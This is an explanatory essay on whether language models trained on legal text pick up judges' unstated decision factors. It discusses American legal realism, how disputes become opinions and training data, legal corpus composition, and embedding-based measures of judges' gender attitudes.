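# Whether language models absorb extra-legal decision factors from legal corpora

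## The realist claim about judges and the question it raises for language models

American legal realism was a movement of law professors, practising lawyers and judges who tried to describe how courts actually decide cases. It was at its height in the 1920s and 1930s, and its best-known members included Karl Llewellyn, Jerome Frank, Max Radin, Herman Oliphant, Underhill Moore and Felix Cohen. They opposed a view that *Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (Etchemendy, 2021) calls Legal Orthodoxy and finds in the work of Christopher Columbus Langdell and Joseph Henry Beale. On that view, judges do not make law, the law has no gaps, and legal reasoning alone can settle any legal question. Llewellyn's answer in 1931 was "Before rules, were facts". Nourse and Shaffer (2009) open *Varieties of New Legal Realism*, their account of the movement's successors, with that line.

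The dispute now bears on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn law from a legal corpus, meaning the opinions, briefs, statutes and commentary among their training texts. If the realists were right, the opinions leave out part of what produced the decisions. A model might learn only the stated rules, or it might also pick up the unstated considerations from regularities in the texts. The difference matters for anyone who uses a model to predict or decide cases, and for proposals to define how an AI system should behave by pointing it to the law.

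### The core claim

In the standard modern reconstruction of legal realism, *Rethinking Legal Realism*, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter (1997) attributes to all the major realists the descriptive thesis that judges respond primarily to the facts when deciding cases. A looser version is that judges decide by what they think would be fair given the facts, and that rules explain less of the outcome than the judges' opinions suggest.

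The word "primarily" matters because almost no realist thought that rules never affect decisions. "Facts" here means facts that no rule makes relevant. Every judge trivially responds to facts that rules do make relevant, such as a driver's speed when there is a speed limit. Leiter contrasts the realist claim with formalism, the claim that judges respond primarily to legal reasons such as statutes, precedents and deductions from them. From here on, a formalist decision is one that follows the stated rules alone, while a realist decision responds partly to facts and considerations that the rules do not mention.

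Some of the evidence was testimony from judges. Chancellor James Kent, an early nineteenth-century New York judge, wrote in a letter that he first mastered the facts and saw where justice lay, then searched the authorities, where he almost always found principles to suit his view. But he claimed that his moral sense decided the matter only half the time.

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, confessed more fully in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). He wrote that he decided plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. In difficult cases, he went through all the available material, brooded over it and waited for "the hunch", a sudden feeling for the right result. He then looked for a legal category to support that result. In one patent dispute, one side called a device an invention of the highest order and the other called it a mere mechanical advance. Hutcheson told the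 lawyers that he would wait for his hunch. He then found for the patent and wrote an opinion so well reasoned that it satisfied even the lawyer who had no patience with hunches. He admitted a limit, which is that a judge must appear reasonable and feels uncomfortable without an existing category that at least seems to support the result.

This is introspection by one judge, who assumed that his colleagues worked the same way. A hunch is a way of arriving at a decision, and it leaves open what the judge was reacting to. In the patent case, the hunch was about whether there was an invention, which is the decisive question in patent law. An experienced judge's intuition may come from legal learning. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats good intuition as a skill that repeatedly guides people to the correct path. Hutcheson's essay therefore shows that a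 judge can reach a result before finding the reasons for it, but not that anything outside the law produced the result.

The realists disagreed about what the hunch responds to. Frank emphasized the individual judge's personality. He proposed replacing the conventional formula, in which rules times facts equals the decision, with one in which the stimuli affecting the judge times the judge's personality equals the decision. If he was right, outsiders could rarely know enough about a judge to predict the decision. But most realists wanted to predict decisions, and Leiter argues that their program makes sense only on the assumption that judges share enough training and professional experience to react similarly to similar facts. He reconstructs this as an inference to the best explanation. Decisions fall into patterns that the stated rules do not explain, so something the judges have in common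 probably does. Leiter concedes that the realists did little more than hint at what that common element was.

The disagreement matters for language models because a reaction that many judges share recurs across thousands of opinions, whereas a personal quirk appears only in one judge's work. Quirks can still be regular. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used 18,937 French appellate rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, training some prediction models on a single judge's rulings and another on rulings pooled from many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score (a measure that combines how often a predicted outcome is right with how many of the actual outcomes the model finds) of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the pooled model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. What a model learned about one judge did not carry over to others. Frank was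 therefore probably too pessimistic about prediction, at least where a judge's past decisions are on record and the law leaves the judge much discretion.

The claim is also limited to contested cases, especially those on appeal, though popular summaries tend to omit this. Llewellyn wrote that in any case doubtful enough to make litigation respectable, at least two contradictory authoritative premises are available. One reason is that lawyers can legitimately read a precedent either strictly or loosely, so one earlier case can yield two rules. A review on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, notes that in *The Theory of Rules* Llewellyn repeatedly insists that rules can, and often do, guide judges. He blamed the contrary impression on scholars' habit of studying appellate cases.

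### Fairness intuitions, situation types and policy leanings

A fairness intuition is a judge's sense of what is fair between the particular parties. Suppose a lease requires written notice of renewal by 1 March, and a shopkeeper who has rented the premises for thirty years sends hers on 2 March because she spent the week in hospital. Neither the lease nor the applicable law excuses lateness for illness. A judge who finds eviction too harsh may decide that a casual remark by the landlord waived the deadline, but might not read the same remark as a waiver if the tenant were a careless national chain. Llewellyn called such sympathies "fireside equities". On Leiter's reading, Llewellyn and his allies thought these sympathies sometimes influence judges, but less than the general pattern of the transaction does.

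That general pattern is the situation type, a recurring set of facts, narrower than a legal category, to which courts tend to respond in the same way. Llewellyn illustrated this with a line of New York sales cases. The courts applied a rule that a buyer who rejects a shipment and formally states his objections gives up all other objections. The rule looked harsh, because some buyers could not have known of the other defects when they rejected the goods, and in some cases the seller could not have cured the defects anyway. Llewellyn went back to the facts and found that in each of the harsh cases the market price had fallen and the buyer wanted to get out of a bad bargain. He concluded that the courts were using a rule about the form of rejection to hold buyers to their commitments. Oliphant made a similar argument about promises not to compete. Some realists reorganized their teaching accordingly.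 Leon Green arranged a casebook on torts, the law of civil wrongs, by surgical operations, keeping of animals, traffic and the like, where other casebooks had chapters on negligence and strict liability.

Policy leanings are a judge's views about which rules or results are good for society, including the views that divide political parties. If a statute requires factories to use the "best available" filter and does not mention cost, a judge who thinks regulation generally burdens industry too much may read "available" as "affordable", while a colleague with the opposite outlook may, on the same facts, read it as "in existence". In political science, the idea that such leanings drive decisions became the attitudinal model, associated with C. Herman Pritchett, Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal. *Law and Behavior* (2014), a book review in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the model's core idea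 as the claim that ideology, not law, is the most important determinant of what judges do, and credits the realists with anticipating it. The realists' own studies dealt more with trade practice and economic sense than with party politics, although Cohen complained in 1935 that no publication set out the political, economic and professional backgrounds of the judges.

These factors overlap. A dislike of buyers who use technicalities to escape bad bargains is a fairness intuition about the buyer, and perhaps also a policy in favor of reliable commerce. The factors still differ in what would change the result. In the lease case, a different detail about one person would change it. In the sales cases, a different market movement would, whoever the buyer is. In the filter case, a different judge would, even on the same facts.

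### What makes a factor extra-legal

An extra-legal factor is a feature of a case, party, advocate or judge that affects the decision even though the applicable law does not make it relevant. The severity of an injury affects damages, but it is not an extra-legal factor because the law makes it relevant. A litigant's accent is legally irrelevant, so it is an extra-legal factor only if it affects the outcome.

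It is hard to decide what the law makes relevant. Leiter observes that the quarrel between formalists and realists presupposes some way of telling legal reasons from nonlegal ones, and several legal doctrines deliberately blur that line. The oldest is equity, the branch of law that developed to relieve the harshness of strict rules. Hutcheson quotes its traditional definition, the correction of the law where its generality makes it deficient. If a court has an equitable power to excuse late renewals, the shopkeeper's illness is a legal reason, and a judge who gives it weight is following the law. Negligence law also blurs the line, because a court cannot apply the "reasonably prudent person" standard without a view of how people ought to behave.

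Llewellyn, a realist, led the drafting of Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales of goods that American states have widely adopted. The article imposes a duty of good faith, which includes following reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing in the trade. Leiter points out that a judge who enforces this duty enforces the norms of commercial culture, which is what the realists thought judges were doing anyway. In the older New York cases, a falling market was an extra-legal factor because the rule on rejection did not mention it. Under a good-faith standard, the same fact can be evidence that the buyer's objection was a pretext.

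Whether a factor is extra-legal therefore depends on the body of law, and often on the particular question within it. Remorse, for example, may be relevant to a sentence but not to guilt. Zambrano's custody rulings show why extra-legal factors can be hard to identify. The French Civil Code lists considerations for the judge, including earlier arrangements and the child's wishes, but does not say how to weigh them. Two judges who weigh them differently may both be following the law, so a stable difference between judges does not prove that an extra-legal factor is involved. The cleanest tests, for both judges and models, use a rule that clearly excludes the feature being studied.

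### How a language model learns from text

During pretraining, one stage of its development, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Given the words "the judgment of the district court is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "affirmed" and "reversed". Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows in the document more probable. This process rewards anything that helps prediction, whether it is grammar, a rule of contract law or a habit of the courts. It does not label which sentences are doctrine and which are background.

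The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of instructions with good answers, people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and rewards for success at tasks. Any of these can change how the model handles a legal problem. For example, raters who prefer careful answers that cite rules will push it toward formalism, while those who prefer compassionate answers may push it the other way.

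Most people who present a legal case to a language model use an assistant. Its answer therefore reflects its post-training as well as the legal corpus and a much larger amount of other writing, such as news, fiction and online argument.

### Absorption and its four questions

A model has absorbed a factor from legal text if changing the factor while the law stays fixed changes the model's decision, and if training on legal text caused this effect. The definition is strict because four questions are easy to confuse, and each needs a different kind of evidence. Llewellyn's falling market can serve as the example throughout.

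One question is whether the factor leaves a trace in the text, meaning a regularity in the wording, facts, citations or outcomes of texts from which a reader could infer an unstated factor. If opinions that apply the waiver rule harshly also tend to mention a drop in prices, the corpus contains a trace, even if no judge connects the two. Researchers can establish this without a language model, as Llewellyn did by reading cases. If judges leave the price out of the statement of facts, there may be no trace.

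A model represents a factor if its internal activity, as it processes a case, carries information about that factor. Researchers commonly test for this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the factor from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the information may play no part in the model's answer, just as a judge may notice a party's wealth and give it no weight.

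Testing whether a falling market changes a model's decisions calls for a counterfactual edit, in which the experimenter changes one feature of the case description and nothing else. Here the edit would replace the falling market with a steady one and leave the contract, the defects, the notice and the rule as they were. Models can also react to incidental changes in wording, so the experimenter needs repeated runs and comparison edits that should make no difference. The direction of any effect also matters, because a model that became more lenient to buyers in a falling market would be responding to the market, but not in the way courts do.

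Legal text is only one possible source of a model's view that people should keep their bargains. The model could also learn this from novels and newspapers, or acquire it in post-training. To trace the effect to the legal corpus, researchers would ideally compare models that differ only in whether their training included that corpus. If they can't, they can compare a base model with the assistant built from it. This separates the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, but it can't isolate the effect of judicial opinions from that of other pretraining text.

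Negative results are also ambiguous. If a falling market does not affect an assistant's answers, the base model may never have learned the pattern, or post-training may have suppressed a pattern learned in pretraining. In the second case, the base model would have absorbed the factor under the definition above, but the assistant would not.

### Two rival expectations

One expectation, which follows fairly directly from the dominant realist position, is that models absorb the hidden factors along with the doctrine. If judges react to types of situations in regular ways, and opinions report enough of the facts, then those facts help predict the outcome better than the stated rule alone, and next-word training rewards whatever improves prediction. Hutcheson's account also supports this expectation, because if a judge settles the result first and then selects categories to justify it, the parts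 of the opinion depend on that result. A model that absorbed these factors would reproduce some of what judges do, including things they would not defend in public.

Models may instead learn only the formal reasoning. In an April 2026 lecture, the law professor Eric Posner argued that models train on the "official story" of the law, without access to what actually moved the judges (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). The realists give a reason to agree with him. Radin traced a judge's feel for standard transactions to experience as a citizen and a lawyer, and a model has no such experience apart from what people have written down.

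In the sales cases, a model that has absorbed the situation type should apply the waiver rule more readily when the market has fallen. If it has learned only the official story, the price should make no difference. A model might also absorb some factors and not others. An opinion may well mention market conditions, but a judge who rules for the shopkeeper out of sympathy has good reason not to mention the hospital.

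## How a decided case becomes training text

A language model can learn a factor from legal text only if some record of it survives from the original dispute to the training set. Before a model can learn from the case of the shopkeeper who renewed her lease a day late, she and the landlord must fail to settle, their lawyers must file briefs, a judge must decide and give reasons, a court or publisher must release the ruling, and a developer must choose to train on it. People discard information at each step, some because they want a particular result.

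### Which disputes reach a judge

If the landlord agrees to renew at a higher rent, the dispute ends in a private agreement. The two sides' reasons for settling, including their guesses about how a judge would react to the hospital stay, are known only to them and their lawyers.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the standard model of this choice in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Each side estimates the probability that the plaintiff, the party who sues, will win. Let J be the amount at stake, and let C be the extra cost, to both sides together, of litigating instead of settling. The parties go to court only if

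plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > C / J

Suppose the lease is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost the two sides a combined $30,000 more than a settlement. They will go to trial only if the shopkeeper's estimate of her chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points higher than the landlord's. If she puts it at 70% and he puts it at 30%, they will litigate. If the estimates are 60% and 40%, both would gain by settling.

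Two sides seldom disagree about their chances enough to litigate when the law and the evidence clearly favor one of them, so litigated cases cluster near the line between winning and losing. Priest and Klein showed that if both sides have the same amount at stake, the plaintiffs' share of wins approaches 50% as the parties' estimates of their chances become more accurate, whatever the legal rule is. Actual win rates often differ from 50%. McAlister (2021) notes in *Missing Decisions* that during one twelve-month period, federal appeals courts reversed fewer than 5% of appeals in the category that covers state prisoners' claims. A prisoner without a lawyer may lose little by appealing, and the officials he sued may see little reason to pay him, so the assumption of equal stakes fails.

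The clustering still matters for a legal corpus, because the realists confined their claim largely to close cases, and a language model trained on litigated disputes is exposed to more of those than a practising lawyer is. But the same model of settlement also implies some extra-legal factors will be hard to find in opinions, because lawyers use what they know about judges when they estimate how a case will come out. If every commercial lawyer in New York had known that courts held buyers to their bargains in a falling market, both sides would have expected that result and most of those disputes would have settled. The factor would have determined who paid whom but appeared in few opinions.

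### What the lawyers put in writing

The shopkeeper's lawyer has good reason to mention the thirty years and the hospital in the brief, alongside the legal argument that the landlord waived the deadline. The landlord's lawyer will quote the lease and leave out the shopkeeper's health. Each brief is one-sided, but together they contain much that the judge may later omit from the opinion.

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) included briefs in *Pile of Law*, their large open collection of legal text, because they found judicial opinions more authoritative and less argumentative in style, and wanted argumentative language too. They also observe that some lawyers feel professionally obliged to use stereotypes when doing so may help a client, for instance in immigration cases or in defending people accused of sexual assault. A brief can therefore show what a lawyer believed would sway a judge,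 whether or not it was legally relevant, but not that the lawyer was right.

Some information about a case is lost before this stage. A court's docket, its file on a case, generally omits evidence that neither party cites. Privacy rules remove more, and they differ between countries. American federal courts redact birth dates and account numbers but normally leave the parties' names in civil cases, while German judgments omit all identifying information. A name that suggests a litigant's ethnicity can therefore reach a model through American judgments but not through German ones.

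### Why the statement of facts matters most

The judge decides the case and then writes the opinion. *May it Please the Bot?* (Dempsey and Teninbaum, 2020) reports that the *Judicial Writing Manual*, a handbook for American federal judges, recommends five parts for a full opinion: an introduction giving the nature of the case and its result, the issues, the material facts (those that matter to the legal question), the legal principles and their application, and the final order. A judge who follows the manual therefore has an official reason to leave out the hospital, even if it determined the outcome.

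An opinion presents the facts before the reasoning, but the judge usually writes both after reaching a result, knowing which facts are needed to support it. The judge could write an accurate statement of facts for either result. An opinion for the shopkeeper might begin with her thirty years on the premises, describe the landlord's friendly remark about another term, and mention near the end that her notice came a day late. An opinion for the landlord might give the date in the lease, the date of the notice and the absence of any written change to the terms.

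This part of the opinion matters most to the realist question because it describes the situation the judge responded to. If judges react to types of situations that the rules do not mention, most of the evidence must be here. Developers also train models on it together with everything that depends on it. The training data of *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a language model for political and legal affairs, includes court judgments that each contain the factual description, the judicial reasoning and the outcome.

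When judges choose which facts to mention after deciding a case, their choices can distort what a model learns in two ways. They can erase a real influence, as when the judge never mentions the hospital, or create a false one. Suppose the length of a tenancy never sways any judge, but judges who have already decided for the tenant like to mention a long tenancy because it makes the result look fair. Long tenancies and tenant victories will then appear together across thousands of opinions, and a model trained on those opinions could wrongly learn that long tenancies help tenants. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher needs an account of the facts written before the decision, such as the briefs or the trial record.

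Legal rules can also slant an opinion's account of the facts. McAlister's article opens with *Jones v. Gelb*, a 2017 decision of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England. Antonio Jones, a prisoner, alleged that an officer pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in full arm and leg restraints, shortly after knee surgery, and that the officer said he wanted him to "die quick[ly]". A trial judge ruled for the officer without a trial, but the appeals court set that ruling aside because a jury could find that the officer had acted maliciously. Nearly every detail favors Jones. A court reviewing a ruling made without a trial has to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the party who lost, and that rule is enough to explain the slant, even if the judges felt no sympathy for Jones.

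Sometimes the winning side's lawyer drafts the court's findings of fact. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a sex-discrimination case, the trial judge announced that the plaintiff had won and then asked her lawyer to propose detailed findings. The judge let the city object and did not simply copy the draft. The Supreme Court criticized judges who copy such drafts word for word, but it treated even copied findings as the trial court's own. *The Supreme Court and Opinion Content* (2008), by Pamela Corley, used plagiarism-detection software to compare the parties' briefs with the Supreme Court's majority opinions and found that the justices also reuse wording from the briefs. Some overlap is unavoidable because briefs and opinions discuss the same statutes and precedents. Where judges borrow more than that, a model trained on their opinions may seem to learn the judge's view of a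 case when it is partly learning an advocate's.

### Which decisions become public

Many trial courts publish few of their rulings, so the shopkeeper's case would probably enter a corpus only if it were appealed, and might not even then. The best figures come from the federal appeals courts, where about 88% of decisions on the merits are "unpublished", meaning the judges did not select them for the *Federal Reporter*, the main printed series. These decisions are often short and perfunctory. McAlister writes in *Downright Indifference* that nearly 90% of these courts' work looks nothing like the opinions in law students' casebooks.

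Many "unpublished" decisions are available online, and scholars had long assumed that the commercial databases held nearly all of them. McAlister tested this in *Missing Decisions* by comparing the courts' own counts of merits decisions with the contents of Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. In one twelve-month period the courts reported about 34,000 such decisions, and about 27% of them were missing from all three databases. In some years the figure reached 40%. Rantanen's response, *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, points out that the estimate rests on summary tables and leaves out the Federal Circuit, whose tables use a different format. He questions the precision of the count but accepts that many decisions are missing.

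McAlister traces the gap to a clerical choice, the label a panel of judges gives its ruling. The databases collect decisions mainly from free court websites, where anyone can download a ruling labeled an "opinion of the court". A ruling that a First Circuit panel labels a "judgment" generally stays in PACER, the federal courts' public docketing system, which charges for access to documents. The databases left out *Jones* for this reason, although it relied on other circuits' law and arguably made new law in its own.

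The missing decisions appear to disproportionately involve people without lawyers, criminal defendants and noncitizens. *Invisible Adjudication* (Kagan, Gill and Marouf, 2018) found that Westlaw lacked many unpublished decisions in immigration appeals, and in some circuits most of them. The decisions that do appear are also less informative for these groups. McAlister (2023) found that rulings in appeals brought without lawyers are much shorter than those in similar appeals with lawyers, and more likely to give thin reasons. A corpus therefore contains especially little detail about some of the people whose cases a judge's sympathy, or lack of it, might affect most.

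Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Michael Livermore, a law professor, warned in 2009 that leaving out unpublished decisions "almost surely skews results" toward finding more extra-legal influence. This is probably because unpublished decisions include many routine appeals in which the law leaves little to decide. Training text made up mostly of published opinions would therefore overstate how often judges exercise discretion.

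### Commentary

If the shopkeeper's appeal produces a published opinion, a law professor may write about it. The professor can read the briefs, mention the hospital, and argue that the court has been protecting small tenants for years without saying so. Llewellyn's point about falling markets entered the literature this way. But commentators have their own commitments, and their work reflects the political lean of law professors as a group.

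Open training sets contain little legal commentary, such as law review articles and casebooks. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of roughly 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes about 6.25 million openly licensed research papers. Only 30,888 of them (0.5%) are about law, compared with 2.4 million about medicine. Casebooks make up about 0.05% of the Pile of Law. Many law review articles are free to read but not openly licensed, so a developer who copies text from the wider web may have far more. Training sets for specialized models can also differ. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for legal reasoning, lists law review articles and commentary among its sources.

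### What legal corpora contain

The Pile of Law is the best-documented large legal corpus. It combines 35 sources and was about 256 gigabytes when released. The sizes and shares below include both the training and validation portions.

| Part of the Pile of Law | Size (GB) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Court opinions from CourtListener, a free online archive | 79 | 31% |
| Filings in lower courts, including briefs and exhibits | 70 | 27% |
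| Business contracts | 56 | 22% |
| Decisions on veterans' benefits | 18 | 7% |
| Federal and state codes and federal regulations | 10 | 4% |
| Other, such as legislative hearings and casebooks | 23 | 9% |

Only a small share of this "law" consists of codes and regulations, the rules as legislatures and agencies enact them. Opinions and lower-court filings together make up more than half. The lower-court filings go back only to 2018, so most of the older opinions have no matching briefs. *Jones*, from March 2017, falls just before that period. The collection is mainly American. Henderson and colleagues explain that licensing terms kept out some foreign judgments, including those on the main free site for British and Irish cases.

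Another widely used source is the Caselaw Access Project, a Harvard-led effort to digitize American case law. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes how the project scanned 40,000 printed volumes, with more than 40 million pages, to obtain 6.7 million cases. Character recognition introduced errors, and later processing corrected some of them. Because the collection was made from printed books, it leaves out decisions that were never printed.

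Developers then filter the text. The Common Pile team ran the Caselaw Access Project's decisions through a minimum-length filter and classifiers for toxic language, and redacted e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The length filter removes very short orders. Henderson and colleagues note that judges in discrimination and harassment cases commonly quote abusive words from the evidence, so a toxicity filter could remove opinions about prejudice more often than other opinions. *LegalOne* keeps selected legal documents from the past five years, which reduces the amount of outdated law. The same cutoff applied to American cases would exclude all the sales decisions that Llewellyn studied.

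Some newer collections are much larger. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), which assembles mostly American government and legal documents, calculates that its data contains at least ten times as much content as the Pile of Law. But the size of a corpus does not show how much of it records disputes. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025), an older model, LegalBERT, was trained on about 11.5 gigabytes of data, of which 34% was American contracts and 28% was American court cases.

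Developers of specialized legal models usually start from a general model and continue its pretraining on legal text. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, concludes that case documents are the most important type of text at this stage in every language it covers. Court text is a small part of general-purpose pretraining data. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025) describes an open dataset of about 2 trillion tokens, of which 13.8 billion come from the Caselaw Access Project and 22.6 billion from CourtListener, or about 1.8% together. This share is probably higher than in most general models' training data, because the dataset favors public-domain text. The recent publicly documented models that the paper lists were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, of which the same court text, used once, would make up between 0.1% and 0.3%.

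These shares are at best a rough guide to influence. Developers often repeat sources that they consider valuable; the Common Pile's team repeated some of theirs up to six times in a training run of 1 trillion tokens. Even with a small overall share, court opinions can also make up nearly all the training text on a narrow subject, such as the rejection of goods under New York sales law. They are a much smaller part of the text on broad questions, such as whether people should keep their promises.

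Outsiders cannot do this arithmetic for closed models such as GPT-4o because they do not know how much court text the developer used, whether it included briefs or licensed databases, how often training repeated it, or which opinions the filters removed. A developer may also pay lawyers to write or grade answers during post-training without disclosing the instructions it gives them. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests inherently shape these models and that judges should not treat their output as neutral evidence of how people use words. These unknowns also make it hard to attribute a closed model's legal decisions to legal text.

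### Posner's official-story argument and the reply

According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of his April 2026 lecture, Posner described a gap between how judges publicly justify decisions and how they actually make them, which he called the "paradox of the official story". He argued that models miss judges' motives, as well as the pressures of working in a hierarchy of courts and reckoning with political and social reactions. Models may therefore reproduce the rhetoric of judging without the reality behind it. In an experiment reported in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant. This result fits his argument, but post-training could also produce it.

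The argument is sound for majority opinions but too broad for legal corpora as a whole. More than a quarter of the Pile of Law consists of lower-court filings, in which lawyers raise considerations that a judge may later leave out of the opinion. Henderson and colleagues included Supreme Court dockets partly because these can sometimes help explain why the Court ruled as it did.

Dissents disclose more, because a dissenting judge has reason to name what the majority passed over. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a county had not violated the constitutional rights of a young boy whom social workers failed to protect from his father's beatings. In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun accused the majority of "sterile formalism" and argued openly for compassion in judging. Statements of facts are selective, but they can include details that no rule requires. The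 realists and their successors also wrote down what they believed judges were really doing, so the published literature includes the theory of the hidden factors.

None of these sources reveals the judge's actual motive, which Posner says a model lacks. A brief shows how a lawyer tried to persuade the court. Blackmun's dissent shows his sympathy and his opinion of the majority, but he could have been wrong about his colleagues. Realist scholarship may teach a model to state that judges favor sympathetic parties without making the model favor them. Posner remarks that law students tend to apply rules as rigidly as AI does, even though students read dissents and commentary as well as majority opinions.

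But a model may not need the motive if opinions report the relevant facts, such as falling prices, often enough. Posner partly concedes this when he says AI is remarkably good at finding patterns across recurring sets of facts. His argument is stronger for influences that no participant has reason to record. A judge who rules narrowly to avoid reversal, or affirms because he has forty other appeals to decide that month, will not usually say so, and the lawyers on both sides probably will not know.

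## Measured traces of judges' attitudes and politics in legal text

Posner argues that judges' motives stay hidden, but their written opinions may still differ in ways that correlate with their attitudes or politics. Researchers have compared word use and citations across very large numbers of opinions and found regularities connected with judges' attitudes toward women, their political party and their views on economics. These findings concern the texts alone, not what a language model learns from them.

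### How an embedding association test works

Most of the research on attitudes uses word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word and that a program learns from the words appearing near it. "Attorney" and "lawyer" seldom stand side by side, but both appear near "client", "court" and "fee", so their lists come out similar. GloVe, a widely used program for this, counts how often words i and j occur close together. It calls that count X(i,j) and looks for lists of numbers w that make this total as small as possible:

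sum over all pairs of f(X(i,j)) × [w(i) · w(j) − log X(i,j)]²

The term w(i) · w(j) is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and f is a weight that stops very common words from dominating. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

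In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan built a test on this measure, the Word Embedding Association Test. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The researcher chooses two sets of target words, such as male and female words, and two sets of attribute words, such as career and family words. Each target word gets a score:

s = average cosine with the career words − average cosine with the family words

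The effect size d is the average score of the male words minus the average score of the female words, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the target words' scores. It runs from −2 to 2. Suppose a set of opinions produced these invented figures:

| Target word | Average cosine with "salary" and "office" | Average cosine with "home" and "children" | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
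| he | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| man | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| she | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| woman | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The male words average 0.15 and the female words −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation is about 0.16, so the effect size d is about 1.9, close to the maximum. To check whether chance could produce this difference, the researcher regroups the four words into two pairs in all six possible ways. Only the real grouping reaches 0.30, so chance alone would give this result one time in six. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes more generally that a large effect size does not guarantee statistical significance.

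The test has known faults. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that it systematically overestimates bias, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect may be an artifact of how the word vectors are spread out. Even a sound result doesn't show where the association came from. If an opinion accurately reports that a father worked for a railway while a mother raised the children, it strengthens the association between men and careers, whatever the judge thinks about men and women.

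### Gender attitudes, judge by judge

Researchers can separate judges' attitudes from the facts of their cases by comparing judges who hear similar cases. The federal appeals courts, also called circuit courts, assign cases to panels of three judges roughly at random, so judges on the same court in the same year see a similar mix of disputes. If one judge's opinions associate men with careers and women with families more strongly than a colleague's do, differences in their cases are less likely to be the reason.

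Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) used this feature of the courts in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*. They took 380,000 published circuit opinions from 1890 to 2013 and trained separate GloVe embeddings on each judge's majority opinions. They then subtracted the average vector for ten female words from the average for ten male words to get a "male minus female" vector. They built a "career minus family" vector in the same way, using words common in opinions, such as "company" and "employee" for career and "wife" and "parents" for family. A judge's gender slant is the cosine between the two vectors. Zero means no association, and a higher value means a stronger stereotype.

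Ash and colleagues kept only judges with at least 1.5 million words of text, because embeddings trained on much smaller collections often failed to distinguish men's first names from women's. That left 139 of the roughly 1,000 judges who had served. For each judge, they trained embeddings on 25 random resamples of the judge's sentences and took the median slant. The average slant across judges was 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and almost every judge's slant was above zero.

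Female judges had a slant about half a standard deviation lower than male judges, and judges born after 1930 had a lower slant than those born before 1920. The party of the appointing president made no difference. Among judges with the same number of children, those with at least one daughter had a slant 0.49 standard deviations lower. That estimate is based on 98 judges and is only weakly significant. But chance decides whether a child is a girl, so the result suggests that the measure reflects something about the judge as well as the cases.

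Few sentences show the stereotype openly. The median judge wrote only 38 sentences containing both a female word and a family word. In a separate check, a law student read pairs of opinions that had all ruled in favor of women's rights, one by a high-slant judge and one by a low-slant judge, and chose the one with more empathy toward women. The student chose the high-slant judges' opinions less often, which suggests that the wording differed even though the result was the same.

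The estimates below relate slant to what the judges did. They compare judges within the same court and year and control for the judge's sex, party, age group, religion and education.

| Outcome | Change when slant is one standard deviation higher | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge votes against expanding women's rights in a gender-related case | 4.1 percentage points more likely | 61% |
| Judge votes to reverse a female trial judge, relative to a male one | 1.0 point more likely | 16% for women, 18% for men |
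| Senior judge assigns the majority opinion to a woman, when at least one is on the panel | 1.7 points less likely | 38% |
| Judge's opinion cites at least one opinion by a woman | 1.0 point less likely | 38% |

The gender-related cases concern reproductive rights, sex discrimination and sexual harassment. The effect of slant on votes in these cases is roughly a third of the difference between Democratic and Republican appointees. The effect did not shrink when the researchers excluded all gender-related opinions from the embeddings, so it does not come only from the language judges used to explain those votes. It also held when they controlled for the share of a judge's clerks who were women, which matters because clerks often draft opinions. Slant also predicted conservative votes in other ideologically divisive cases, about two-thirds as strongly. It may therefore partly reflect general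 conservatism, although controlling for a judge's votes in those other cases did not change the result on women's rights.

The results on colleagues bear more directly on extra-legal factors, because no law makes a trial judge's sex relevant to whether the ruling was correct. Appeals courts reverse female trial judges less often than male ones, and low-slant judges account for nearly all of that gap. High-slant judges reverse men and women at similar rates. Ash and colleagues point out that high-slant judges may be reversing women too often, or low-slant judges may be reversing men too often, and that they cannot tell which without an independent measure of the rulings' quality. They also cannot rule out that high-slant judges are reacting to some feature of the rulings that women tend to make. The citation result is the weakest, since the effect halves and loses significance when the embeddings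 leave out gender-related cases.

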